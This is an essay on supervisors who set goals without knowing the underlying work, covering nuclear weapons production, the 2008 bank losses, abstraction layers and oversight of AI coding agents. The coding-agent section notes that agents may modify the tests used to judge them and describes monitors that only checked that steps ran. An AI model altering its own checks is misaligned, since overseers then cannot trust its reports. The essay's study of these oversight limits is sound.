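The NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank or forgotten how to make it, in a reply reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency said that retirements had made it harder to build a new plant from scratch, and that problems are normal when anyone starts to produce something so complex. It added that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

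Both sides can be right. The agency evidently had enough of a recipe to reconstruct the process, but the recipe left out a necessary impurity. Its old employees could not have told the agency about the impurity either, because the old equipment had produced it without their knowledge. The case therefore fits the idea of tacit knowledge less well than people often assume, since nobody at Y-12 had a feel for the impurity as a paper-maker has for paper.

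This is awkward for premise 2, because the first makers had years of execution behind them and still understood what they were making less well than the people who had to start again. While the old line ran, a faulty specification did no harm because people could keep doing what had worked. Stopping production exposed the fault, and correcting it left the NNSA with a better specification than it had ever had. Making something for years can therefore keep an organisation able to make it without teaching anyone what to specify if conditions change. However, an experienced operator might have remembered which batches went wrong, which would have given the engineers a place to start looking.

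People drew opposite lessons from the case at the time. Some used it to argue for a new warhead that wouldn't need such materials. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the pro-disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, concludes from the same Los Alamos article that the agency had only needed to give Fogbank some attention, and that existing programmes were enough to keep old warheads safe. Another post from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blames poor planning and managerial incompetence. GAO gives that explanation some support, noting that the new plant's one-year delay almost exactly matched the warhead's. Even with another year, the engineers would still have had to find the impurity, though they might have done so before the deadline.

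The loss of knowledge and the bad management were also connected. Whoever decided in 2000 that a substitute was unnecessary was setting a goal based on an outdated picture of what the agency could do. The accounting firm's managers misjudged their staff in a similar way when they gave up their software.

### A requirement from the 1960s

The same audit describes a much less publicized failure that has more to do with goals. The NNSA was also refurbishing the B61, a bomb dropped from aircraft. One critical material had to meet a military requirement from the 1960s. When tests suggested that reused material wouldn't meet the requirement, the agency tried to develop a new material, overspent by $11 million, and failed to produce it.

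The requirement turned out to be obsolete because the Defense Department no longer used the bomb in the conditions the NNSA was testing for. The military command responsible should have checked this in 2001 or 2002, but it took two more years to tell the NNSA and another two to formally change the requirement, in March 2006. The NNSA could then use the original material, taken from bombs the military had retired. It finished on time, but refurbished less than a third of the bombs it had first planned to, at almost twice the cost per bomb.

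In this case the executor had a complete written specification and followed it, but the customer no longer knew why the requirement was there. Manufacturing skill at the NNSA could not have replaced that knowledge, though engineers who talked regularly with the people who would use the bomb might have asked about the requirement sooner. The Air Force officer in charge of oversight could also have raised concerns about the testing, but Air Force officials said he lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do so.

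Fogbank and the B61 therefore had opposite problems. Fogbank's customer knew what it wanted, but the written process left out something the product needed, while the B61 document included something the customer no longer needed. An organisation that has stopped making a thing has fewer chances to discover either mistake, because people usually learn during production that a specification requires too little or too much.

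### When the customer has gone quiet too

Britain's Astute submarine programme had both problems. The Barrow shipyard had last designed a nuclear submarine, the Vanguard class, in the 1980s, and many of its designers had left by the time it won the Astute contract in 1997. At the same time, the Ministry of Defence, which had previously led submarine design, left that to the contractor. It had also been cutting the technical staff who might have noticed that the contractor was in difficulty.

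The ministry later commissioned the American research organisation RAND to study what had happened, and Schank, Lacroix and colleagues published the study in 2011 as *Learning from Experience*. According to the summary reproduced on the website NR-HA, the ministry and the shipbuilder both greatly underestimated the effect of the long gap since the last submarine, and also underestimated what shifting responsibilities to the private sector would mean. The summary recommends giving each responsibility to whichever side can better manage the risk. A customer has to know a good deal about submarines to judge which side that is.

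By 2009 the first three boats were almost five years late and about £1.35 billion over budget, according to a House of Commons research paper. Designers from Electric Boat, an American yard that had kept designing submarines, supplied the missing expertise, and the ministry rebuilt some of its own oversight. The NNSA could not borrow expertise for Fogbank, because nobody else had been making it. How long an organisation takes to recover may depend less on how much knowledge it has lost than on whether anyone else is still doing the work.

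The effects of the ministry's losses are hard to separate from those of the yard's. A strong technical staff at the ministry might have caught the yard's mistakes, and an experienced yard might have managed without that help. Submarines also go over budget at yards that have never stopped building them. The Naval Submarine League, an American association, nevertheless concludes that skills in designing, building and managing submarines generally atrophy unless someone deliberately maintains them. It recommends recording what each programme learned and under what circumstances, because not every lesson applies to the next boat.

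### Designers who can't test

Nuclear weapon designers have been in an extreme version of this position since the United States stopped full-scale tests in 1992. They may still specify a weapon, but they can't set one off to see whether they were right. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) used interviews with designers to argue that physics and computer programs alone could not settle whether a new design would work. Designers also relied on judgment, which they had formed by seeing their predictions succeed or fail in tests and had passed on to younger colleagues in person. MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted that if testing and design stopped for long enough, nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, because that judgment would die out with its holders and later generations would have to reinvent some of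 what their predecessors knew.

The history of the first atomic bomb supports the claim about tacit skill. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The physicists thought the hard part would be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. They were some of the best physicists in the world and their theory was good, but they misjudged the difficulty of their own goal because none of them had built anything like it.

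History gives less support to the idea that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Several countries have since built them, with varying amounts of outside help, even though each had to work out a great deal for itself. Engineers also managed to make Fogbank again without the people who had first made it. In practice, "uninvention" may mean a delay of something like eight years.

Los Alamos has been trying to preserve its knowledge of weapons design. *Transforming learning* (Gibson, 2026), an article in the laboratory's own magazine, describes how the laboratory prepares people to work on the W93, which the article calls the country's first new warhead in nearly 30 years. A physicist there says it takes 5 to 10 years to become truly productive in weapons design. New designers can take a three-year internal course for up to 20 hours a week. A separate team has recorded more than 100 interviews,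 many with employees close to retirement. Ron Cosimi, a retired test director, says that knowledge used to pass from one person to another, "and now a lot of it is gone." The W93 team is also documenting its decisions and the reasons for them, so that the designers of the next warhead will not have to guess.

Writing down reasons would have helped with the B61, where the military needed to know what a requirement was for. It would have helped less with Fogbank, because people can't record a reason they don't know. Records are also useful only to people who can understand them. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores in American warheads before it stopped in 1989. It documented everything along the way, according to Coggeshall (2020) in *Raiders of the Lost Archive*, and its notebooks, welding procedures and drawings fill hundreds of boxes in a vault in Denver. An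 official who has never seen a weld might not know which of these records to consult, although a welder could probably learn a lot from them.

Gibson offers little evidence that the new training produces better judgment. The laboratory estimates that an online guide saves each new member of the W93 team 55 hours of searching, but this measures convenience. The need for judgment is also rising. The Los Alamos Study Group, which opposes much of the laboratory's weapons work, reports that officials at a conference in early 2026 expected to design and develop new weapons in a third to a half of the time it had taken before. If designers still take 5 to 10 years to become productive, most of the people who will have to decide whether those faster designs are good enough must already be in training.

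## Did bank executives and boards understand the risks they approved before 2008?

Before 2008, the leaders of several large banks relied on an untested assumption without realising it, whereas the weapon designers at Los Alamos know that they can no longer set off a weapon to find out whether it works. The banks held tens of billions of dollars in securities based on American mortgages. These securities would be dangerous only if borrowers all over the country defaulted at once, which had not happened in the years the banks' models covered.

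There are three common explanations for why bank executives and boards approved these risks. They may not have understood the risks, they may have understood them but had good financial reasons to continue, or the specialists who advised them may have been wrong too. Only the first explanation clearly supports the argument that supervisors who only set goals lose the understanding needed to set them well. If the specialists were wrong, a chief executive who spent every morning on the trading floor might simply have adopted their mistake.

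### A pool of a hundred loans

A bank makes a mortgage security by pooling many mortgages and selling the right to the repayments in layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses. The highest loses nothing until losses have wiped out all the others, so it pays the least interest. Bankers called the top tranche "super senior" when it ranked above other tranches that already had the best credit rating, AAA.

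Suppose a pool holds 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and a loan that defaults pays nothing. The lower tranches absorb the first 15 defaults, so the senior tranche loses money only if at least 16 loans default. If the loans default independently, the chance of that is 3.7 in 100,000. If they all default together or not at all, the chance is 5%, about 1,350 times higher. Each loan is equally risky in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed correlation between defaults.

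Real loans are somewhere in between, which can make the senior tranche more likely to lose money than at either extreme. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, and each loan has a 32% chance of default in a slump and a 2% chance otherwise. The average is still 5%. But a slump would almost always cause more than 15 defaults, so the senior tranche has about a 10% chance of losing money, though it would usually lose less than if every loan failed.

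The banks' own securities were harder to analyse because they were mostly collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A bank made these by pooling tranches from many mortgage pools and dividing them into tranches again. Euromoney's *CDOs* blamed the losses on originators and rating agencies that had badly underestimated the correlation between loan defaults. Any director could have asked what would make all the loans fail together, even though few could have calculated the correlation.

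### UBS

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, more than most of its competitors. About half of the write-downs were on super-senior CDO tranches, of which it held $50 billion. Its regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, found in *Subprime Crisis* (2008) that UBS did not know the extent or nature of its exposure until early August 2007.

The bank had reached the same conclusion in a report to its shareholders that April. A company facing angry shareholders may prefer looking ignorant to looking reckless, and the regulator relied partly on the bank's own inquiry. But the regulator also interviewed people at the bank and found no evidence that the risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it.

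The shareholder report explains how $50 billion could go unnoticed. According to passages quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, the CDO desk insured many of its holdings against only the first 2 to 4% of losses and "considered the position as fully hedged." Past price movements suggested this was enough. Suppose the desk held $1 billion of these securities with 3% protection. If they lost 30% of their value, the insurance would pay $30 million and the bank would lose $270 million. Senior managers saw only net figures, which left out any holding the desk considered hedged. Holdings with this partial protection caused about 63% of the bank's super-senior losses in 2007.

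UBS also relied on value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose over a short period, except on its very worst days. The estimate is based on past prices, and Euromoney's *Editors letter* points out that UBS used data from five years when prices were calm. The bank treated the super-senior tranches as adding nothing to value at risk, so they did not appear in its main risk reports either.

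The board's goals made super-senior tranches attractive. It wanted the investment bank to overtake its competitors, but it was cautious about risk, and UBS repeatedly refused requests for higher risk limits. The tranches seemed to offer more profit without more risk. They earned very little per dollar, so the desk had to hold a great many of them, and it could do so because UBS lent cheaply to all its businesses whatever they bought. The balance sheet had no hard size limit until mid-2007. This resembles Goodhart's law because the business grew where measured risk was lowest, though that could happen without anyone cheating.

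Experience also seems to have misled UBS. The bank had lost heavily on commercial mortgages in Switzerland in the 1990s and concluded that securities it could sell were safer than loans it would have to keep. That was a reasonable lesson, but in 2007 UBS could not sell the securities for anything close to the price it expected.

Some approvals also gave managers little real control. Managers approved the partial hedges one transaction at a time, and the process started only after the desk held the securities. The regulator thought that approval of the holdings themselves may therefore have been a "fait accompli".

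The bank's leaders received one useful warning. After an in-house hedge fund, Dillon Read Capital Management, lost money on mortgages, the internal auditors told a senior risk committee that an AAA-rated CDO could lose its protection much more suddenly than other AAA-rated debt. The committee asked for a detailed review of the investment bank's holdings, but the results arrived only after the crisis had begun. Meanwhile, the managers who ran the business could see the housing market getting worse, but in May 2007 they wrote a paper still forecasting considerable growth and asking for much higher risk limits.

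### Citigroup

The American bank Citigroup had a similar problem, but its leaders' testimony gives more evidence about whether better reports would have helped. Its chief executive, Charles Prince, was a lawyer by training. Robert Rubin, who chaired the board's executive committee, had been US Treasury secretary and, before that, a trader and senior executive at Goldman Sachs.

By late summer 2007, Citigroup had about $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), which investigated the crisis for the US government, broke this down in follow-up questions to the bank. Citigroup had described about $13 billion of it as its subprime exposure. Another $16 billion was super-senior debt that the bank held directly. The other $27 billion came mostly from liquidity puts, which were promises to buy super-senior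 securities back from investors who could no longer finance them. A liquidity put costs the bank nothing until investors use it, so it is easy to leave out of a report on what the bank owns.

Prince and Rubin knew about the exposure "no later than September 9, 2007," according to the Commission's staff notes, which Fortune reported (2016). This is compatible with Rubin's testimony, quoted in Salon's *Rubin says he learned late of Citi's risky bets* (2010), that he did not recall knowing before September that the bank had kept the securities. By then the bank probably could not have sold them without a large loss.

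Rubin told the Commission that he could not have found out for himself. "You really are depending on the people who are there to tell you," he said, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. The Commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, replied that Rubin had been either "pulling the levers or asleep at the switch." Rubin was surely right that a director can't read every trader's position book, but a director can ask for a list of the bank's largest holdings, including those everyone considers safe.

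Prince's testimony suggests that such a list would not have helped much. He told the Commission that if someone had reported $40 billion of AAA-rated, "zero risk" paper on a $2 trillion balance sheet, it "would not in any way have excited my attention," as HousingWire reports. The holding was only 2% of the bank's assets, but it was large compared with shareholders' capital, which is much smaller and has to absorb the losses. Prince therefore needed both an accurate report and a reason to doubt the "zero risk" label. He said that risk managers, regulators and other banks had all believed it too.

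Both men had an obvious interest in saying that everyone had been mistaken, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report partly supports them. In a chapter on CDOs, the Commission wrote that Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS "had believed their own models" and had kept the tranches that seemed least risky.

The bank's next actions are harder to explain by ignorance. On 15 October 2007, five weeks after the date in the staff notes, it told investors that its subprime exposure was $13 billion. It disclosed the larger figure in November and estimated that it would lose $8 to 11 billion that quarter. The Securities and Exchange Commission later brought a case over the disclosures, but according to the staff notes, as quoted by Martens and Martens (2017), its complaint named neither Prince nor Rubin. Whatever the reason for the delay, it concerns what the bank told investors about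 a risk it had already taken, so it is poor evidence of whether the bank's leaders understood that risk when they approved it.

### Checking the ratings

Some banks did better than others, which suggests that the knowledge their leaders needed was available. Supervisors from five countries compared large financial firms in the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). The firms that came through 2007 best had people who could assess the loans behind a security, and they did not simply accept the rating agencies' ratings. Some sold a small part of a holding to see what price it would bring. Firms with larger losses had tended to rely on the ratings.

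Information also moved more freely within the better firms, as the Hedge Fund Law Report notes in its summary. A trader who sees prices falling can then warn a colleague who is still buying. Analysts in UBS's own research group were publishing doubts about subprime loans and the models used to value them, but they worked separately from the trading desks and did not expect AAA-rated securities to suffer.

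A trial sale is a useful test for a goal-setter because it requires very little knowledge of CDOs. It works the way Hayek thought prices worked, since the buyer's offer reflects doubts the seller may never have heard. UBS already had similar evidence, because outside investors did not want super-senior tranches at such low interest rates. Its desk kept the tranches partly for that reason and took the lack of demand as a sign that they were safe but unattractive, although investors may also have wanted more interest because they saw more risk.

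The comparison has limits. The supervisors studied just 11 firms, according to The CFO's *Stress test*, and they already knew which had lost money when they judged the firms' methods. That knowledge makes it easy to find careful habits in the firms that did well. They also wrote in March 2008, before the worst of the crisis. Still, some competitors began reducing their exposure to American housing as early as the third quarter of 2006, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody could have known.

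### Directors who knew banking

If ignorance at the top caused the losses, banks whose directors knew more about finance should have lost less. In *Subprime crisis and board (in-) competence*, Hau and Thum (2009) examined the careers of 592 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. They explained on VoxEU that they scored each member on 14 yes-or-no questions: three about education, six about experience in finance and five about management. One question was whether the person had ever worked in banking. Banks whose boards scored lower on finance tended to lose more in the crisis.

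According to INSEAD Knowledge, private banks' boards scored about three times as high on financial competence as state-owned banks' boards, and the average loss at state-owned banks was about three times as high. Many of the state-owned banks' board members were political appointees with no background in banking.

But the two kinds of bank also differed in other ways. For example, state guarantees had let many public banks borrow cheaply until 2005, and those banks had to invest the money somewhere. With only 29 banks, it is hard to separate the effect of the directors' knowledge from that of state ownership.

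In the United States, the pattern was almost the reverse. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis. These banks did slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it. Minton and colleagues considered whether powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve whatever the executives wanted, but concluded that this did not explain the results. They think the directors supported more risk because it seemed likely to benefit shareholders at the time.

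*Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) covers 200 German cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their boards took more risk but did not perform better. Froneberg and colleagues suspect that entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident. Hau, Radach and Thum nevertheless maintain in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (2024) that research in many countries has confirmed the link between competent boards and better performance.

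Both results could be right if a little financial experience affects directors differently from a lot. A director who has never worked in finance may not know that a high rating needs questioning, so a little experience could save the bank from an expensive mistake. A director with a long career in finance may know what to ask but also feel more comfortable with risk, or care more about returns to shareholders. Extra knowledge would then affect which goal she chooses, not only how well she chooses it. Nobody has shown that this happened. The German scores also measured careers, and a director could have worked in a bank for decades without ever seeing a CDO.

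### Ignorance, pay or shared error

People who argue that bankers knew the risk but had financial reasons to continue often cite a remark by Citigroup's chief executive, Chuck Prince, in July 2007 that as long as the music was playing, he had to keep dancing. Prince was talking about loans for corporate takeovers rather than mortgage securities, so the remark is weaker evidence than it seems. It does show that a chief executive could expect trouble in one market and still feel unable to leave before his competitors did.

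Executives who foresaw the collapse had reason to sell their own shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that bank chief executives did not reduce their holdings before the crisis, showed no sign of having hedged them, and suffered enormous losses. Banks with chief executives whose interests were closer to shareholders' did no better than the rest, and possibly worse.

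*Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* studied the 14 largest American financial institutions from 2000 to 2008 and concluded that pay had encouraged excessive risk. An executive who has taken out enough money in good years can lose heavily on his remaining shares and still come out ahead. That would give him a reason to accept more risk than he should, but it doesn't show that he knew the super-senior tranches were dangerous. If he had known, he would have made more money by selling his remaining shares before they fell.

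Pay may also have discouraged people from finding out what the risks were. In its shareholder report, as quoted by Lanka Business Online, UBS admitted that pay had offered "insufficient incentives to protect the UBS franchise long-term." The Swiss regulator found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn larger bonuses. Both can be true, because a trader whose bonus depends on this year's profit gains nothing by checking whether an AAA-rated holding deserves its rating.

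The evidence therefore suggests that the specialists at UBS made a mistake. The traders and risk controllers thought the holdings were safe, so the reports to their superiors left them out. Their superiors' ignorance probably made the losses larger. The board was already cautious and might well have stopped at $20 billion if it had seen the full amount, even without knowing what was wrong with the ratings.

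If Prince's account is honest, his ignorance of the size of Citigroup's holdings mattered less than the specialists' error, because he would have accepted the holdings anyway. However, he and Rubin had no independent way to detect that error. The board's lack of understanding best explains the losses at Germany's public banks, although state ownership may account for some of them. It is the weakest explanation for the American banks with expert directors, who seem to have wanted more risk and underestimated how much they were taking.

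## When can goal-setters safely ignore the layers beneath them?

An AAA rating let bank directors approve a security without studying the mortgages inside it, with bad results. But people rely on simplifications like this all the time, usually without harm. The first programmers wrote machine code, the numeric instructions a processor carries out. From 1957 they could write in the language FORTRAN instead, and a program called a compiler translated their work into machine code. Very few programmers write machine code today, yet they build software that nobody could have built in 1957. Faster computers explain part of this, but it would be hard to argue that programmers became worse at saying what a program should do.

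A language like FORTRAN is an abstraction layer, which lets people use the layers beneath it without knowing how they work. If supervisors could treat subordinates, suppliers and AI systems the same way, premise 1 would be false for most of their goals. In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar calls abstraction "a license to forget" and points out that nobody who builds an app also keeps the compiler, the processor and the quantum mechanics in mind.

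### How to hide a decision

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas explained how to divide a program so that people can safely forget most of it. His example is a program that makes an index. It repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end, then prints all the versions in alphabetical order, so a reader can find *Seeing Like a State* under "State" as well as "Seeing".

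Most programmers would divide this program into steps, such as reading the titles, shifting the words, sorting and printing. Every step would then work directly on the stored text, so changing how the text was stored would mean changing every step. Parnas instead put all the code for storing the text in one module. The other modules call it to get, say, the third letter of the second word of a title, so the programmers writing them don't need to know where that letter is stored. A change in storage then affects only one module. Parnas called this information hiding, because each module hides a decision that someone may later want to change.

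He thought the second design was also easier to understand one part at a time, though he called this a subjective judgment. He found a mistake in it too. One module was required to deliver the shifted titles in a particular order. Nobody needed that order, and requiring it ruled out a simpler version that would have produced the titles alphabetically from the start.

That mistake matters because an interface describes only what a layer already offers, and goal-setters may need to know what else it could offer. The aircraft-engine makers kept engineers who understood digital controllers partly for this reason.

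### Rooms and thermometers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, who studied organisations, asked when people can treat the parts of any complicated system separately. He imagined a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, but the whole building takes days. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only through their overall temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough.

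Simon compared departments to rooms, because employees deal mostly with colleagues in their own department. One thermometer is enough for a room once the temperature inside has evened out, and if departments work the same way, a director might need only one or two figures from each. Hayek's complaint that statistics leave out differences such as location shows where this can go wrong. Empty freight wagons don't spread themselves evenly along a railway, so a director who knows only that there are 400 can't tell where they are.

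Other systems have too many connections between their parts for goal-setters to safely ignore the layers beneath them. *Complex systems* (2011) gives the example of a business lobby that influences both a government's policies and a healthcare system's strategy, so it doesn't belong inside either. Konrad Hinsen thinks Simon's architecture is uncommon even in software. Fiat's engineers had a similar problem with quietness and crash protection, which each depended on many components.

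Parnas and Simon's arguments suggest that a goal-setter can ignore a layer if its interface fully specifies its behavior, it interacts only weakly with other layers, and its failures are rare and easy to see. Simon uses a safe to show why visible failures help. If the safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, a thief would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average to open it. If each dial clicked at its correct setting, he would need only about 500, because he could set the dials one at a time. Likewise, people can correct a layer by itself if its errors show up there, but they may have to search every layer if errors appear only in the final result.

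### A query that takes an hour

Few layers meet these conditions completely. In his 2002 essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, the programmer Joel Spolsky proposed that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." A layer leaks when details beneath it affect people who were supposed to be able to ignore them. One of his examples is SQL, a language in which people specify the data they want and leave the database to work out how to find it. Some SQL queries run thousands of times slower than others that return the same results.

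Suppose a theatre's manager wants to know how many tickets each customer has bought, and the database holds 2,000 customers and 2,000 bookings. The database could search all the bookings for each customer, which would take 2,000 × 2,000 = 4,000,000 steps. Or it could go through the bookings once, adding each to the right customer's total, and then list the customers, which would take 2,000 + 2,000 = 4,000 steps. Scattered Thoughts' *Unexplanations* (2024) explains that database software can find this kind of shortcut by itself. But if the theatre's database finds it for only one of two equivalent wordings of the request, and the manager uses the other, the search will take 4,000,000 steps.

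Her query then takes a thousand times as many steps as it needs to. At 10 million steps a second, it still finishes in 0.4 seconds, so she has no reason to look into it. Years later, the theatre has 200,000 customers and 200,000 bookings. The same query now takes more than an hour, while the other wording would take 0.04 seconds.

Fixing the query requires knowing how the database searches, which SQL had let everyone forget. The manager needs that knowledge after years of having no reason to learn it. Spolsky concluded that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning." He wouldn't hire a programmer who knew only a high-level tool, because that person would get stuck whenever the tool failed to hide the details beneath it.

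A slow query is at least easy to notice. Spolsky also describes a mail system that kept people's forwarding instructions on a separate machine. When that machine failed, the system found no instructions, so it did not forward new messages, and a few disappeared.

A critic quoted in Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* calls the law "overly dogmatic" because some abstractions don't leak. The critic also thinks it doesn't account for how much abstractions achieve. Without them, every part of a program would depend on every other part, and nobody could maintain it. The theatre's case supports both sides. The manager needs an expert for perhaps one afternoon in ten years, so she has little reason to study databases herself. But she has to recognise that the delay is a fault, and someone still has to know how to fix it.

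### Is a coding agent such a layer?

Ferris and Bonilla (2026) compare coding agents with compilers in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*. When checking every machine instruction became impractical, people found other ways to decide whether they could trust a compiler. Researchers published a proof in 1967 that a compiler for arithmetic expressions was correct, and the US National Bureau of Standards had a set of FORTRAN test programs by 1973. Later researchers found ways to check each translation separately, proved that a realistic compiler was correct (2009), and tested compilers on large numbers of random programs (2011). By then programmers had relied on compilers for half a century, so much of their trust must have come from everyday experience, and coding agents could earn trust that way too.

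A compiler can be proved correct or tested against a definition of what the original program means, but a request in ordinary language has no such definition. If a manager asks an agent for automatic refunds, no test can show whether it was right to refund the booking fee until somebody decides the policy. Ferris and Bonilla also point out that agents work in systems that change as they act, and that agents, unlike compilers, may modify the tests used to judge them.

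The case study follows a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a platform that handled scheduling, payroll and other tasks for a healthcare practice. She could not have written the code herself and did not try to review all of it. She approved the plan for each feature, had a separate agent review the code, and tried the result on a private copy before releasing it.

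This worked well for anything she could see on a screen. She could not see whether a backup was usable, and several monitors that appeared to verify this checked only that certain steps had taken place. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A separate report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 60 out of 100 checks return a result and 57 pass, such a report shows 95%, even though the other 40 results are unknown. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and triggered repeated repair attempts, which disrupted the platform.

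She learned to check the tests by recreating a known failure and seeing whether they caught it. Ferris and Bonilla later compared her checks with 84 items from security standards and regulations that she had not consulted, and found that the checks already covered 69. They warn that this doesn't prove the platform was secure, and that one operator's experience may not apply to others. She managed without knowing the code, but only by learning a good deal about the checks. The reviewing agents also belonged to the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same problems.

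### Debt as leverage

Haldar accepts that agents are not compilers yet, but argues that cognitive debt can still be worth taking on. A mortgage gets a family a house decades sooner, and a new company may sensibly accept messy code to reach customers before its money runs out. Debt increases both gains and losses, which is why people in finance call it leverage. Haldar thinks that for some kinds of app, people can already treat the written description as the real program and have an agent regenerate the code as needed.

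The comparison with a mortgage is imperfect because a borrower knows how much he owes, whereas the developer who expected a landmine in his AI-generated code didn't know how much trouble it would cause. The argument works better for code that nobody will need to understand later, such as a program that draws one chart for one meeting.

Anthropic's engineers made much the same distinction in 2025. They tended to give Claude throwaway code, work they could check easily, and parts of a project that were "sufficiently decoupled from the rest". These are close to Parnas and Simon's conditions, though the engineers seem to have found them by trial and error. One compared his growing trust in Claude to his use of Google Maps, which began with unfamiliar routes and extended to his daily commute. Drivers can build trust this way because they find out on every trip whether they have arrived, whereas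 the woman with the healthcare platform would not have found out about a bad backup until she needed it.

Haldar also concedes that agents currently do enough of the work to distance people from it, but don't do it well enough for people to stop checking. Programmers therefore end up in the monitoring role that Bainbridge warned about.

### Leaders who once did the work

When details of a lower layer start to affect the goals, a goal-setter who used to work in that layer should have an advantage. Amanda Goodall has looked for this advantage in several kinds of organisation. *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) examines the 100 American hospitals that scored highest in each of three specialties (cancer, digestive disorders and heart care) in a 2009 magazine ranking, and checks whether their chief executives had trained as doctors. Doctors ran 235 of the country's 6,500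 hospitals, but 51 of the top 100 for cancer. Cancer hospitals run by doctors scored 31.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 23.6 for the others. Across the three specialties the gap was 8 to 9 points, about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

Goodall stresses that this doesn't prove doctors are better leaders, because the best hospitals may be more likely to look for a doctor to lead them. Whether the chief executive was a doctor accounted for only 9% of the variation in cancer scores. Part of each score came from a survey of doctors, who might think more highly of a hospital run by another doctor. A doctor in charge may also help by attracting talented staff, which would raise a hospital's score even if its goals stayed the same.

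*Why Do Leaders Matter?* (Goodall, Kahn and Oswald, 2011) has better data because it follows the same organisations over time. It covers 219 coach-seasons (one coach with one team for one season) in the NBA, the top American basketball league, between 1996 and 2003. A team coached by a former all-star player finished perhaps six places higher, in a league of 29, than one whose coach had never played in the NBA. The difference appeared within 12 months of a new coach's arrival, and the link between playing and coaching success held after accounting for lasting differences between teams.

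The coaches had reached that standard as players about 20 years earlier, so they may have kept what they learned for a long time. But they may also have been unusually able people who would have coached well anyway. Better players tended to be more successful coaches, and ability could explain that as easily as experience could. Coaches also watch the game every day, so they are not detached from the work the way a head office can be. And basketball probably changed less in those 20 years than war did between the siege of Ladysmith and the Somme.

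Artz, Goodall and Oswald studied ordinary supervisors in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (2017). In a 1990 survey of about 6,000 young American workers, those whose supervisor had risen through the company, or had started or owned it, were slightly more satisfied with their jobs. The difference was 0.047 points on a four-point scale, about 7% of a standard deviation, but nearly as large as the difference associated with being married. Across their American and British data, they found that a boss's technical competence predicted job satisfaction better than anything else they measured. Satisfaction also tended to rise when a supervisor's competence rose, even among workers who stayed in the same job.

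Some of these measures relied on workers' opinions of their boss, and people who enjoy their jobs may give kinder ratings. People can also be happy working for someone who sets poor goals. None of the three studies measured the quality of goals directly. The American banks with more financial experts on their boards did worse in the crisis.

### Questions to ask about a layer

The conditions for ignoring a layer can be put as questions. The answers below are for a compiler, a building contractor and an AI coding agent:

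| Question | Compiler | Contractor | AI coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the interface fully state what the layer will do? | Almost, because the language has a definition | Partly. A good contractor asks about gaps in the contract | No. The agent may fill gaps in the request without asking |
| Are failures rare? | Yes, after decades of use and testing | Past customers can give some idea | It depends on the task and the model |
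| Are failures easy to see? | Not always, but serious ones are rare | Some stay hidden for years, such as a bad joint in a pipe behind a wall | Often on a screen, but seldom in a backup |
| Does the layer interact weakly with the rest? | Mostly, apart from its effect on speed | Yes for a garden wall, no for rewiring a house | Yes for a single chart, no for a change throughout a large program |
| Can anyone explain a leak? | Yes, compiler specialists | Usually the contractor or a competitor | Perhaps nobody, if no one has read the code |

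Whether a goal-setter can safely ignore the details of a contractor's or an agent's work depends heavily on the job. A goal-setter who can't judge an agent's code may still safely ask it for a chart, or pay someone to read the code that handles refunds.

A good record alone doesn't make it safe to ignore the layers beneath. In 2006, the AAA rating on a mortgage security would have passed the second question, because failures had been rare for years, but failed the fourth, because the loans beneath it all depended on the same housing market.

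## What if supervisors learn about the work only from the system they supervise?

If nobody has read the code an agent wrote, the easiest way to find out how the code works is to ask the agent. It will usually give a clear answer within seconds. But the supervisor then depends on one system both for the work and for what she knows about it.

Earlier supervisors could usually check what they were told against another source. A general who doubted a report could send a second officer to look, and officials in Washington could compare the number of enemy dead with the number of captured weapons. A supervisor who asks an AI system to explain the field, summarise its work and list her options can't check its answers unless she finds another source herself.

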